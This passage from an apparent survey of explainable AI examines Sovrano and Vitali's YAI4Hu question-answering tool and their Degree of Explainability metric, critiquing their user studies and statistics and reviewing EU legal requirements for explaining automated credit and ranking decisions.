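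| Paterakis and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The robot categories are bound to cover the questions in the dataset, because Wachowiak created them from those questions. A fair test would collect questions from different people about different robots and count how many fit the categories. Sipos and colleagues ran this kind of test on the XAI Question Bank by applying it in a different setting from the one it was made in.

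The earlier experiment by Lim, Dey and Avrahami is better evidence that answers can help, but the researchers chose what to explain. To find out whether answering people's own questions helps, researchers would have to collect the questions, answer them for some participants and not for others, and then test what everyone understood. None of the studies in the table did this.

In the robot data, some participants wanted to know whether the robot had enjoyed its work. It may be unwise to answer this question as they expect. Wachowiak and colleagues cite a UK AI Security Institute survey in which 61 per cent of people thought it wrong for a chatbot to express emotions, and only 19 per cent thought it acceptable. People can also benefit from information they don't ask for. Mary would benefit from learning that checking her own credit report does no harm, even if no applicant in a study asked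 about it.

### Questions people don't know to ask

All these studies depend on people having questions, and nobody can ask about something they don't know exists. If Mary doesn't know that a neural network learns from past cases, she won't ask whether those cases included people like her.

Giving people a list is one way around this. Three of the birdwatchers became more curious during the interview, apparently because they saw questions they had never considered. But people may tick almost everything, as they did in the same study. Kim and colleagues dealt with this by asking how much effort they would make to get an answer, which separated the few strongly curious people from the rest. Someone who doesn't understand why a question matters may still dismiss it, even if the answer would be useful.

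Watching people work, as Sipos and colleagues did, avoids suggesting questions to them, but it misses questions about problems that don't occur during the session. In 25 minutes, an art historian may never encounter an error that would make her ask about the training data. Wachowiak and colleagues tried to make up for this with 22 scenarios and a second prompt that invited questions beyond what people had just seen, but each participant still saw a given robot do a given job only once. The researchers expect people who live with a robot to ask less about what it can do and more about why it has departed from its routine, and they would like to follow users over a longer period.

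An explainer can raise things that the other person would not have thought of. Fisher describes a study of 51 pairs in which one person explained the board game Quarto to the other. The researchers divided the game into small topics, such as the shape of the pieces. On average, explainers mentioned 49 per cent of the topics and explainees 20 per cent. Explainees were the first to bring up about four topics each, for example by asking a question, so they did not have to ask for most of what they heard about the game.

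In a further experiment, the researchers trained explainees to give only neutral signs that they were listening. The explainers then said less, and what they said was less varied. A person who doesn't know what to ask may therefore get a poorer explanation even from someone who knows the subject and is willing to help.

A program could use Sovrano and Vitali's archetypes to generate questions that nobody has thought to ask. If it applied "what" and "why" to every term on Mary's page, it would produce "What is a credit inquiry?" even if neither she nor any previous applicant had asked it. It would also generate many questions whose answers she doesn't need, so it would have to choose which answers to show her first.

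## YAI4Hu: a tool that answers questions nobody asked

Francesco Sovrano and Fabio Vitali of the University of Bologna built YAI4Hu, short for "Explanatory AI for Humans", a program that generates questions in this way and selects answers to show. It takes a single-output explanation, such as the page listing Mary's three targets, and turns terms on the page into links. If Mary clicks on "credit inquiry", a card appears showing passages about inquiries, grouped under why, how, what and other archetypes. Terms in those passages link to further cards. She can also type her own question into a search box.

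YAI4Hu doesn't change the network or CEM. CEM still produces the targets on Mary's page, and the added answers come mostly from web pages about credit. Sovrano and Vitali (2024), in *Explanatory artificial intelligence (YAI)*, argue that explaining takes more than presenting an XAI method's output. Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2025), in *From Explainable to Explanatory Artificial Intelligence*, use almost the same name for a later proposal, in which generative AI would act as the user's partner in understanding.

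### A lecture that begins without a question

Question-answering software normally needs a question to start from, but the university lecturer in Sovrano and Vitali's example can explain something to newcomers by opening with an overview nobody requested.

Achinstein treats explaining as answering a question, but his definition doesn't require anyone to have asked it. The lecture, which Sovrano and Vitali present as an apparent difficulty for him, therefore isn't much of one. Software does have difficulty explaining a subject to people who know nothing about it. They have to start with broad questions, and automated question answering tends to fail on very broad ones, as *From Philosophy to Interfaces* points out.

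Sovrano and Vitali's solution is to treat the overview as a set of answers to implicit questions. A lecturer introducing heart disease might say what angina is and why people have strokes, because students will need to know both. They define explaining as answering an explicit question along with the implicit questions whose answers the explainee needs to understand the topic. "I am fine" answers the question "How are you doing?" without explaining anything. Adding that you had feared a positive Covid test but the result was negative comes closer to explaining, because it also answers "why".

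If Mary has asked a question, the answers to implicit questions are digressions from the main answer; otherwise, they make up the whole explanation.

A program falls back on archetypal questions when it has no information about a user's background, history or aims and no list of frequently asked questions. Sovrano and Vitali predicted that a tool would become more usable as it answered more questions, explicit or implicit. By "usable" they mean that people reach their goals, do so without wasting time or effort, and are satisfied with the tool.

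### Explaining without intention

Sovrano and Vitali found Achinstein's definition, which includes conditions about the speaker's intention and belief, too abstract to program. In 2021 they wrote that answering archetypal questions removes the need for a model of human intention. Their 2022 definition still requires the explainer to answer "deliberately", but no step of the algorithm implements this requirement. They also add a list of question types and a numerical measure of how well an answer fits a question, both of which Achinstein chose to leave out.

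For software, this seems a sensible tradeoff. Mary benefits from learning that soft inquiries are harmless, whatever the motives of the person who wrote the sentence. The developers still intend to help people understand, and they act on that intention when they choose the web pages and design the cards.

However, the new definition doesn't cover the same cases as the old one. In Achinstein's example of John's drinking, one sentence from the doctor is enough to explain John's condition, but Sovrano and Vitali would also expect answers to other questions if the listener needs them. And when the wife says the same words as a criticism, a program that scores sentences can't distinguish her remark from the doctor's.

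Losing the speaker's belief probably matters more than losing the intention. YAI4Hu measures how closely a sentence resembles an answer to a question, and a false sentence about inquiries can resemble an answer as closely as a true one. The developers therefore have to make sure the documents are reliable.

The change also means that a test showing YAI4Hu helps people would be a reason to build similar tools, but not a reason to think Achinstein was right about what explaining is.

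### From web pages to answers

Sovrano and Vitali use the term *explanatory space* for all the explanations a user can reach from the starting page by clicking and asking. Everyone who opens the card on inquiries sees the same text, but users can take different routes through the space. Mary might go from inquiries to credit scores, while another applicant looks up delinquent accounts.

YAI4Hu builds this space from ordinary documents in seven steps:

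1. **Split the text into clauses.** A parser works out the grammar of each sentence, picks out its concepts, and stores the words around a pair of concepts as a template. Sovrano and Vitali (2021), in *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI*, give an example in which the concepts are "angina pectoris" and "oxygen", and the template says that the first happens when part of the heart does not get enough of the second. Putting the concepts back into the template restores the original wording, so the parser's mistakes do limited damage.
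2. **Link the clauses in a graph.** Each concept becomes a point and each template a line between two points. The program also records which paragraph a clause came from and files compound terms under simpler ones, such as "credit inquiry" under "inquiry". The 2021 version of the loan system had about 57,000 links, from just over 60 web pages.
3. **Build a taxonomy.** The program looks up the concepts in WordNet, a database of English word meanings, and groups them under the broader terms it finds there. A card on a general concept can then use sentences about more specific ones.
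4. **Score each clause against each archetypal question.** A language model turns the question into a list of numbers, and does the same for the clause together with its paragraph. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the clause's pertinence. The program discards clauses that score below a threshold.
5. **Assign each answer to one archetype.** Many clauses pass the threshold for several questions. To avoid repetition, the program shows each answer only once, under the most specific question it fits.
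6. **Order and summarise.** The program sorts the answers to each question by pertinence. It then combines a few at a time into a summary, and combines those summaries into shorter ones, which the user can expand again.
7. **Add links.** Concepts in the text become links to their own cards. The program leaves out words that any English speaker probably knows, such as "day", and concepts that don't lie on a shortest path between any two others in the graph.

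An invented example shows what happens to the concept "inquiry" in steps 4 and 5. Suppose the threshold is 0.30 and the documents contain the three sentences below, shown with their scores against three archetypal questions.

| Sentence | Why | How | What |
|---|---|---|---|
| An inquiry is a request to see your credit report. | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| A hard inquiry can lower your score because lenders see new applications as a risk. | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
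| A lender makes a hard inquiry by requesting your report when you apply for credit. | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.49 |

The definition passes only for "what", the sentence about lenders passes for "what" and "how", and the sentence about risk passes for all three questions. If "why" counts as more specific than "how", and "how" as more specific than "what", Mary's card has the sentence about risk under "why", the one about lenders under "how" and the definition under "what". "Credit score" would probably become a link, so she could find out what else affects it.

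The order of specificity takes priority over the scores, so a sentence that barely qualifies as an answer to "why" still goes under "why", even if it answers "what" much better.

The two papers list the questions in different orders. The 2021 order is why, what for, how, who, where, when, what. The 2022 order is what, why, what for, how, who, where, when. Both papers explain that "what for" is more specific than "what", and that the program should fill the most specific questions first. The 2022 order contradicts this by putting "what" first. All three sentences in the example would then go under "what", leaving the other two questions without answers, so the 2022 order is probably a mistake in the text. Sovrano and Vitali also say that other uses may need a different order.

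### The first test: cards against the original page

The 2021 study tested an early version that had cards but no search box. Sovrano and Vitali recruited 103 people in the UK, the US and Ireland through Prolific, and kept 97 after removing those who had answered carelessly. Of these, 48 used the re-created IBM page on its own and 49 used the same page with cards. Everyone answered seven questions in their own words:

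- What did the system decide?
- What is an inquiry?
- Which inquiries affect the applicant's score, hard or soft ones?
- What is an example of a hard inquiry?
- How can an account become delinquent?
- What process did the bank use to decide?
- What are the known problems with this technology?

A human evaluator marked each answer right or wrong. The people without cards were allowed to search the web as well as use what CEM had produced, so that both groups could reach the same information. Many of them did search the web.

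The group with cards scored higher (*U* = 931, *p* = 0.036). The *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the cards had no effect. *U* is calculated by ranking everyone's scores, and for groups of this size it implies that a randomly chosen person with cards would outscore a randomly chosen person without them about 60 per cent of the time, counting ties as half a win. Sovrano and Vitali tested only for an improvement, which is what their hypothesis predicted. A test for a difference in either direction would have given a *p*-value of about 0.07, so the evidence is modest.

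People who used the cards gave slightly lower scores on a standard usability questionnaire than the other group, though the difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.245). On one item, they rated the explanations as significantly more cumbersome (*p* = 0.004). Their median time was also about two minutes longer, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Sovrano and Vitali suggest that learning takes effort, and that people paid to take part in a study want to finish quickly. Choosing which archetypal question to open was also extra work, and some of the text people had to read didn't help with the quiz. The quiz may have made this worse because, according to the 2021 paper, five of the seven questions required people to explore at least two or three cards. However, *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI* lists a minimum of one step for each of the five.

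The researchers argue that adapting the cards to the quiz would have made people faster and more satisfied but taught the researchers nothing of scientific value. This is a fair answer to the objection that they made the tool needlessly awkward, but they still decided which questions a user should be able to answer.

They left out a search box partly because they expected people to start by typing in the quiz questions. The full tool in their next study had one.

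### The second test: the same documents in three forms

The 2022 study compared three ways of presenting the same material:

- **Static text:** the original page with links to the full documents, which would fill more than 50 printed pages. It had a table of contents but was not otherwise reorganised.
- **How-why version:** cards with answers to "how" and "why" only, and no search box.
- **Full tool:** cards with answers to all the archetypes, and a search box.

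Sovrano and Vitali tested each version on the loan system, which had 58 web pages of supporting material, and on a heart-disease predictor they had built for the study, which had 103, most of them from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The predictor's imagined user works on a telephone help desk and has to decide quickly whether a caller should speak to a doctor. The system estimates the caller's risk from facts such as age, blood pressure and cholesterol, and uses TreeSHAP, a form of SHAP for models made of decision trees, to show how much each fact contributed.

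The participants were 68 students of computer science, AI, management and digital humanities at the University of Bologna. Each used only one version. All of them took the loan quiz, but some declined the longer heart-disease quiz.

| Students taking each quiz | Static text | How-why version | Full tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan system | 21 | 18 | 29 |
| Heart-disease predictor | 17 | 17 | 21 |

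The loan quiz had the same seven questions as before, now with multiple-choice answers. The heart-disease quiz had 18, such as what LDL is, what causes angina and how to prevent a stroke. Students were told not to use Google. They were not paid, and they saw the correct answer whenever they made a mistake, which Sovrano and Vitali hoped would make them care about their scores.

The main results cover only some of these students. Sovrano and Vitali removed anyone who got every question wrong, reasoning that they could not have been paying attention. This excluded three people from each quiz, all users of the full tool, so it could only raise that group's average. They then used a short questionnaire to measure how much each student enjoys thinking hard, and kept those with middling scores. They argued that very keen students can cope with 50 pages of text, while very reluctant ones may dislike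 any explanation. By definition, about half of those who took the questionnaire have middling scores, so probably only ten or so people per version remained for the loan system, and fewer for the heart-disease predictor.

The table gives the *p*-value for each comparison with the static text.

| Version and measure | Loan system | Heart-disease predictor |
|---|---|---|
| How-why version, quiz score | 0.05 | 0.35 |
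| Full tool, quiz score | 0.009 | 0.03 |
| How-why version, satisfaction | 0.03 | 0.70 |
| Full tool, satisfaction | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| How-why version, time taken | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Full tool, time taken | 0.80 | 0.42 |

Running many tests makes it more likely that at least one will look significant by chance. Sovrano and Vitali counted three comparisons for each measure, which lowers the usual threshold of 0.05 to about 0.016. Only one result in the table meets that threshold: users of the full tool scored higher on the loan quiz than users of the static text. They point out that such corrections also hide real effects, a reasonable concern with groups this small. The heart-disease result for the full tool (*p* = 0.03) misses the lower threshold, so the study is weak evidence for that effect, though it may well be real.

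The heart-disease quiz was harder, and nobody got more than 80 per cent. Sovrano and Vitali offer another reason why the versions differed less on this system. Many CDC pages already consist of questions and answers, so the static text had some of the structure the cards were supposed to add.

When the results included students who scored high or low on enjoying thinking, satisfaction with the two interactive versions fell and quiz scores for the static text rose slightly. The advantage of the cards may therefore depend on the reader.

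On both systems, a few quiz questions could be answered from the opening page, which was the same for everyone. Yet on the loan system, users of the full tool did better on these questions than users of the how-why version (*p* = 0.008). This puzzled Sovrano and Vitali, who suggest that an effective explanation may need more than a sentence containing the right answer. They also mention that the search box could answer one of the two loan questions. The students with the full tool may simply have been more careful or more able, in which case some of their advantage on the other questions would not be due to the tool.

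### Questions the original page could not answer

The 2022 study had no group that saw only the original page, without any documents. *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI*, which uses the two studies to test a way of scoring texts, reports results for such a group. It also gives the number of students as 89, not 68. The 89 students were split across four versions, with about 20 people each, so the extra 21 are probably a group that Sovrano and Vitali added to test the page on its own, though they do not say so.

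For this analysis, Sovrano and Vitali kept only the quiz questions whose answers were not on the original page. That left five of the seven questions for the loan system and 15 of the 18 for the heart-disease predictor.

On the 15 heart-disease questions, all three versions with documents beat the page on its own:

| Version | *p*-value against the page alone |
|---|---|
| Full tool | 0.0002 |
| Static text | 0.003 |
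| How-why version | 0.02 |

This result is unsurprising, because the page alone contained about a hundredth as much text as the other versions and none of the answers. Students who had only the page had to guess unless they already knew an answer or looked it up elsewhere. Students with the static text also did well, although it wasn't designed to anticipate their questions. Most of the benefit could therefore come from having the documents rather than from organising them by archetype.

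The loan result is more informative. It comes from the Prolific study, in which the tool had no search box and people without cards could search the web, including the pages the cards were made from. People with cards still did better on the five questions the page didn't answer (*p* = 0.007). Having a small collection of relevant pages may have helped as much as the archetypes did, since the other group had to find such pages themselves.

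These results do support a narrower claim, that CEM's or TreeSHAP's output leaves out things a user may need to know.

### Did anticipating questions make the difference?

Comparing the static text with the how-why version best isolates the effect of the archetypes, because both used the same documents and neither had a search box. Users did better on the loan quiz with the how-why version, but the difference was only borderline significant (*p* = 0.05), and there was no clear difference on the heart-disease quiz (*p* = 0.35). The how-why version also changed the interface, and its cards and links may be easier to use than a long document, whatever their headings. Sovrano and Vitali acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of the explanations from that of the interface.

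The full tool did better, but it differs from the how-why version in having both more archetypes and a search box. The search box could answer five of the seven loan questions and 15 of the 18 heart-disease questions, so students could often type in the quiz question and look for the answer in the results. Sovrano and Vitali deliberately included some questions on which the search failed or did not rank the right answer first. But a student who found an answer by searching had asked an explicit question, so her success is not evidence that the tool answers implicit ones.

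The search box could answer 15 of the heart-disease questions, the same 15 that the original page could not. The full tool's strongest result, the *p*-value of 0.0002, therefore comes entirely from questions that the search box could answer. It failed on the other three, which were about the predictor itself, such as which factors had put the patient at medium risk, probably because it searched documents and could not query the model. Users had to read those answers on the opening page.

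The quiz questions also favour the full tool over the how-why version, which had no "what" answers. Sovrano and Vitali wrote both quizzes themselves, based on what they took to be users' main goals, because they could not identify every question a real user would ask. By their own classification, six of the seven loan questions and 15 of the 18 heart-disease questions are at least partly "what" questions. The how-why cards lacked the answer to one question in each quiz, which for loans was the request for an example of a hard inquiry.

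A more basic problem with using a quiz to test answers to unasked questions is that the quiz makes those questions explicit. A student who reads "What is an inquiry?" in the quiz no longer needs a tool that anticipates the question, only one that helps her find the answer. Students also had the tool open while they answered, so their scores measure how well they could look things up, not what they had learned. In a better test, people would explore the page freely, then lose access to it before answering questions they had not seen. If those with cards knew more about inquiries than those who had read the same documents as plain text, they would have learned something from the cards that they had not thought to look for.

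Sovrano and Vitali caution that their pool of students was too small to support strong claims and that the algorithm relies on many approximations. The search sometimes failed to find the best answer. One student, otherwise impressed by its accuracy, noticed that it did worse on general questions beginning "what is" and had to click on the term to get the definition. This gives some support for having cards as well as a search box, since newcomers often ask such questions.

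They have since applied the approach elsewhere. In a doctoral thesis, Sovrano reports that the tools helped produce better explanations of software documentation and legal texts.

The 2022 study did not record students' clicks or scrolling. These records could have shown whether any students opened cards they had no reason to open for the quiz, and so whether they read answers to questions that they hadn't asked and that weren't on the quiz.

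## Degree of Explainability: scoring a text by the questions it can answer

Testing explanations with people is slow, and the results depend on the participants and the quiz questions. Sovrano and Vitali also wanted a measure that a computer could calculate from the text alone, which they call the Degree of Explainability (DoX). Like YAI4Hu, DoX is based on the idea that a text explains a subject better if it can answer more archetypal questions about that subject, in more detail.

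### How to calculate the score

The calculation has five ingredients:

- *Aspects* are the concepts that a text ought to explain. For heart disease they might include "angina", "stroke" and "vessel". Someone can list them by hand, or a program can extract them from a description of the explanandum. The whole set is *A*.
- *Details* are small pieces of the text, usually clauses. *D*ₐ is the set of details that concern one aspect, *a*.
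- *Archetypes* are the generic question forms, such as why and how. The whole set is *Q*.
- The *pertinence function*, *p*(*d*, *q*ₐ), gives a number between 0 and 1 for how well a detail *d* answers the question *q*ₐ, which is the archetype *q* applied to the aspect *a*. A language model calculates it, as in YAI4Hu.
- The *threshold*, *t*, is 0.15. The program ignores any detail whose pertinence to a question is lower than that.

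For each aspect and archetype, the program adds up the pertinence of all the details that reach the threshold. The total is the *cumulative pertinence*:

*P*(*a*, *q*) = Σ *p*(*d*, *q*ₐ), for every *d* in *D*ₐ with *p*(*d*, *q*ₐ) ≥ *t*

It then averages these totals over the aspects, where |*A*| is the number of aspects:

*R*(*q*) = (1/|*A*|) · Σ *P*(*a*, *q*), for every *a* in *A*

Strictly speaking, DoX is the list of these averages, one for each archetype. Two lists are hard to rank, since one text may do better on "why" and the other on "how", so Sovrano and Vitali average again, over the archetypes:

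average DoX = (1/|*Q*|) · Σ *R*(*q*), for every *q* in *Q*

Each detail adds at most 1 to a total, but a text can have any number of details, so the average DoX has no upper limit.

Suppose that the three sentences from the YAI4Hu example, with the same invented scores, make up a whole text about Mary's loan. Let *A* contain only "inquiry" and "delinquent account", and let *Q* contain only why, how and what.

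| | Why | How | What |
|---|---|---|---|
| An inquiry is a request to see your credit report. | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| A hard inquiry can lower your score because lenders see new applications as a risk. | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| A lender makes a hard inquiry by requesting your report when you apply for credit. | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| **Total for "inquiry"** | 0.90 | 1.17 | 1.68 |
| **Total for "delinquent account"** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
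| **Average over the two aspects** | 0.45 | 0.585 | 0.84 |

The definition's 0.12 for "why" falls below the threshold, so it doesn't count. The average DoX is (0.45 + 0.585 + 0.84) / 3 = 0.625.

If we removed "delinquent account" from the list of aspects, the score would double to 1.25 without any change to the text. Scores are therefore comparable only when they are calculated from the same aspects, and a score of 1.25 means little on its own.

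YAI4Hu would show each of these sentences under only one heading, but DoX counts a sentence under every archetype for which it reaches the threshold. The definition therefore adds 0.21 to "how" even though it doesn't tell Mary how anything happens.

### The angina sentence

Sovrano and Vitali give an example with six aspects: heart, stroke, vessel, disease, angina and symptom. The sentence "I am happy that my article has been accepted in this prestigious journal" gets zero, because none of its details concerns any of the six. The sentence "angina happens when some part of your heart does not get enough oxygen" gets an average DoX of 0.29. Its scores for some of the archetypes are:

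| Archetype | Score |
|---|---|
| What effect | 0.59 |
| Why | 0.57 |
| How | 0.57 |
| In what case | 0.57 |
| Who | 0 |
| When | 0 |

The zero for "when" is encouraging because the sentence uses the word to give a condition, not a time, and the language model evidently distinguished the two. However, four archetypes that represent different questions have almost the same score.

Judging by the scores, the program also seems to count parts of the sentence more than once. Each score is an average over six aspects, so the total for "what effect" must be about 6 × 0.59 = 3.54. No detail can contribute more than 1 for any aspect. If "angina" and "heart" are the only aspects that match, the total must include at least four contributions, all from a sentence of 13 words. This fits the way the program divides text into overlapping pieces. From the sentence about the journal, it extracts "I am happy",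 "my article has been accepted in this prestigious journal" and "I am happy that my article has been accepted".

### Where the archetypes come from

Sovrano and Vitali published a list of 25 archetypes in 2022. They took the archetypes from linguistics research on representing the meaning of texts, not from research on what people want explained.

Eight *primary* archetypes are single question words: what, who, how, where, when, which, whose and why. They come from work that encodes the meaning of a sentence as pairs of questions and answers. For the sentence "The lender requested Mary's report on Monday", the pairs might be "Who requested something?" (the lender), "What did the lender request?" (Mary's report) and "When did the lender request it?" (on Monday).

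The other 17, the *secondary* archetypes, come from research on discourse relations, the links between statements, such as cause, contrast and condition. Linguists rewrote these relations as the openings of questions. For example, the causal link in "The bank refused Mary because of a recent inquiry" becomes "What is the reason the bank refused Mary?" Other openings include "despite what", "instead of what", "unless what" and "what is an example of it".

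Sovrano and Vitali believe the list is rich enough to represent any other question. They argue that the primary archetypes can represent any fact, that the secondary ones cover the relations between facts, and that anyone can frame a more specific question by starting from an archetype.

This is plausible as a claim about wording. Even "what if" and "what for", which are missing from the list, are close to "what is the result of it" and "what is the reason". But DoX depends on a stronger claim, because it applies each archetype to a single concept. It scores a text on how well it answers "How?" about inquiries in general, whereas Mary wants to know how she can get from her present record to the bank's targets. A text may answer the general question very well and contain nothing on hers. The same is true of "Why did the bank refuse me and approve my sister?", whose meaning depends on a contrast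 that "why" plus "refusal" leaves out.

Linguists designed these questions to capture what a text already contains, so they describe its contents well. But evidence about what readers need and cannot find in the text has to come from readers.

### What the experiments found

To test DoX as a measure of explainability, Sovrano and Vitali used the loan system and the heart-disease predictor from their user studies. Without the XAI output from CEM or TreeSHAP, the systems' opening pages would report their decisions but explain very little. They reasoned that hiding this output must make a system less explainable, so a sound metric should give it a lower score.

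It did. They then measured the effect of adding web pages about the subject.

| Comparison | Score before | Score after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding CEM's output to the loan system | 0.46 | 1.52 | 3.3 times |
| Adding TreeSHAP's output to the heart-disease predictor | 0.53 | 1.49 | 2.8 times |
| Adding web pages | 0.21 | 21.59 | 103 times |

The starting score of 0.21 is well below the score of about 1.5 that the pages had reached with their XAI output, probably because the list of aspects is longer and many of them don't appear on the opening page.

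These results agree with the prediction, but the formula made any other outcome almost impossible. With a fixed list of aspects, extra text can raise the score or leave it unchanged, and the calculation does not penalise text that is vague, repetitive or confusing. The experiments could still show how much the score rose.

### Does DoX mostly measure quantity?

Hiding the XAI output removes both a certain kind of information and some text. To separate the two effects, a test would have to replace CEM's output with the same amount of other writing about the same concepts, then check whether the score fell.

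The third comparison suggests that the score reflects the amount of text. The score rose about a hundredfold, and in the heart-disease system the supporting documents contained about a hundred times as much text as the opening page.

Suppose we want to improve the text about Mary's loan by adding one sentence. We could explain delinquency, which the text hasn't covered yet: "An account becomes delinquent when the borrower misses a payment." If this sentence's pertinence is 0.10 for "why", 0.55 for "how" and 0.47 for "what", the average DoX rises from 0.625 to 0.795. Or we could define "inquiry" a second time in different words. If the new definition scores the same as the old one, the average rises to 0.783, which is nearly as much, even though Mary learns nothing from the added sentence. The program checks for duplicate clauses, but it may well miss a paraphrase.

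For whole documents, the DoX scores for different archetypes are close together. If DoX were mainly sensitive to the kind of question a text answers, we would expect some archetypes to score high and others low. The scores are probably close in part because the threshold is low. A clause about inquiries has something in common with almost any question about inquiries, so it passes for several archetypes at once, and many such clauses raise the scores for all of them.

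DoX is still better than a word count because it gives no credit for text on other subjects. Longer texts also tend to answer more questions, so a good measure of explainability should rise somewhat with length. Counting only the best detail for each question would remove the credit for repetition, but it would also remove the credit for depth, and Sovrano and Vitali want a detailed answer to score higher than a one-line answer.

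Sovrano and Vitali also connect DoX to three criteria that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed for replacing a vague concept with a more precise one. The new concept should be similar to the old one, exact and fruitful. In DoX, similarity means how much of the text is about the explanandum, exactness means pertinence, and fruitfulness means the number of other explanations the text could support. Carnap was writing about definitions, though, and they acknowledge that they use "exactness" in a different sense. The connection to Carnap's criteria doesn't show that the score measures explainability.

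### Equal weights, and text that is false

The average DoX gives every archetype the same weight. Sovrano and Vitali call this naive, and mention Liao's finding that people often care most about "why" questions. They still keep equal weights because they want an objective score, and any other choice would depend on someone's opinion about which questions matter.

Equal weights are also a choice, however, because whoever compiles the list decides how many archetypes cover each kind of question. Of the 25 archetypes, six ask about time: when, after what, before what, while what, since when and until when. Only "why" and "what is the reason" ask directly for a reason. A text that carefully dates everything could therefore score higher than one that gives reasons, even though a refused applicant would want the reasons. Publishing the score for each archetype, as the original definition of DoX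 allows, would at least let readers apply their own weights.

Like YAI4Hu's scores, DoX does not measure whether a text is true. Sovrano and Vitali define it for information that is already correct, and point out that a wrong explanation can still be of high quality, as discarded scientific theories show. Correct information can also explain very little. They recommend using DoX with a separate check for correctness.

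The separation is reasonable in theory, but anyone who sees only the score may overlook it. If a software fault raised the target for Mary's last inquiry from two months to twelve, her page's DoX would hardly change, though she might wait ten months longer than necessary.

### Judging by intention or by effect

Usability tests and DoX can rank explanations differently. Sovrano and Vitali (2023), in *Perlocution vs Illocution*, argue that this is because the two methods measure different acts. They add Austin's term *locutionary act*, the act of producing certain words, to his illocutionary act and perlocutionary effect. They classify Hempel's, Salmon's and van Fraassen's theories as locutionary and Achinstein's as illocutionary. Theories from cognitive science count as perlocutionary because they require an explanation to repair a gap in someone's mental picture of the world.

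In their view, the right standard depends on the setting. In most work on XAI, anything that correctly reveals something about a model counts as an explanation, whoever reads it. In education, an explanation has to work for the learner, and an account of general relativity that suits a physics student will fail with a three-year-old. They argue that the law follows the illocutionary view. An explanation must give the necessary information in ordinary language, but it doesn't have to suit each person, and each person doesn't have to understand it. A regulator could then judge an explanation without testing it on anyone, and DoX would be a suitable tool.

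Sovrano and Vitali cite their own studies as evidence that DoX measures an illocutionary act. The interactive tool did better on usability than static text with the same documents, though that evidence is mixed, and the two had identical DoX scores. They interpret this as a difference between effect and intention. But the scores had to be identical, because DoX depends only on the text and both versions used the same text. The result illustrates that DoX doesn't measure how a tool organises its material, but it doesn't support their claim about illocutionary acts.

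That claim also depends on their redefinition of the illocutionary act. It fails on Achinstein's own definition, because identical words get identical scores whatever the writer intended. A score calculated from words alone seems closer to the locutionary group in the classification above.

The practical advice holds despite this objection. A school should test whether its pupils have learned something, but a regulator who has to check thousands of documents can't quiz every reader. It is harder to say whether the law requires only information.

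### A trial with real legal requirements

Sovrano and Vitali suggested that DoX could help in legal assessments of automated decision-making. The closest thing to a test of this concerns search rankings. The EU's 2019 Platform-to-Business Regulation requires marketplaces and search engines to tell businesses the main parameters that determine their ranking and why those parameters are important.

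Sovrano, Lognoul and Bacchelli (2023), in *An Empirical Study on Compliance with Ranking Transparency in the Software Documentation*, turned the regulation and its official guidelines into a checklist of 17 questions for marketplaces and travel sites, and 19 for search engines. One question is whether the documentation explains how users can improve their ranking. Three Belgian legal experts then rated how well the documentation of six platforms answered each question, from 1 (not answered at all) to 5 (satisfactory).

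The automated tool that uses DoX worked in four steps:

1. A search program found the 20 paragraphs that best matched a checklist question.
2. GPT-4 discarded wrong answers and combined the rest into one answer beginning with "Yes" or "No".
3. The program calculated the DoX of that answer.
4. It multiplied the DoX by the highest pertinence among the correct paragraphs, to get an overall score.

The DoX step was meant to catch empty answers. "Rankings are based on algorithms" is relevant to the question but should score lower than a sentence that names the factors the algorithms consider.

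When ratings of 3 or more counted as "Yes", the tool agreed with the majority of the experts on 63.89 per cent of the 108 answers. ChatGPT 3.5, which used none of the tool's methods, had the same rate of agreement, and random answers agreed 54.63 per cent of the time. Always answering "Yes" agreed 39.81 per cent of the time, so always answering "No" would have agreed about 60 per cent of the time, on four fewer answers than the tool.

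These figures don't test DoX, because GPT-4 gave the "Yes" or "No" before DoX was used. Sovrano and colleagues tested the scores separately, comparing the pertinence, the DoX and the product of the two for items the experts had accepted and items they had rejected. Accepted items tended to score higher on all three measures. The reported correlations imply that a random accepted item would outscore a random rejected one between 73 and 77 per cent of the time. This is the best evidence that DoX is related to quality as experts judge it. The product did best, but it beat pertinence or DoX alone by at most about four percentage points, so it isn't clear how much the archetypes add to a simple check of relevance.

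The experts' ratings also suggest that more documentation isn't necessarily better. Google's 52 documents, about 87,000 words in total, got an average rating of 2.09, while Amazon's five, about 2,200 words, got 2.57. The checklists for the two companies differed slightly, but not enough to show that length helped.

Average scores also hid differences on individual questions. Tripadvisor's documentation scored 2.63 overall and Booking's 1.75, yet the experts preferred Booking's explanation of how to improve a hotel's ranking, by 4 to 3.33. The 134 non-experts, whom the researchers asked about only four of the questions, preferred it too.

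The official guidelines expect platforms to cover all the main parameters, but no platform stated that its list was complete. This caused problems for the automated scoring, so the researchers removed the word "all" from the question. As a result, a platform could pass even if it left out an important parameter.

The regulation may not last much longer, since the European Commission proposed repealing it in November 2025. The method could work for other laws, but each would need its own checklist. The trial depended on specific questions written by a lawyer, which the general archetypes could not replace.

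### What EU law requires an explanation to answer

The most important court decision for someone in Mary's position, Case C-203/22 *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, came after the 2023 papers. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. She asked for an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

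The EU Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that this is a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data to obtain the result. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easy to access. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court added that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. If a company objects that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

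The court requires an answer to what the XAI Question Bank calls a "how" or "why" question about one person's case, and accepts that answering a "what if" question may be one way to give it. A page like Mary's, with CEM's three targets, would partly meet this requirement, provided the targets are faithful to what the network would do.

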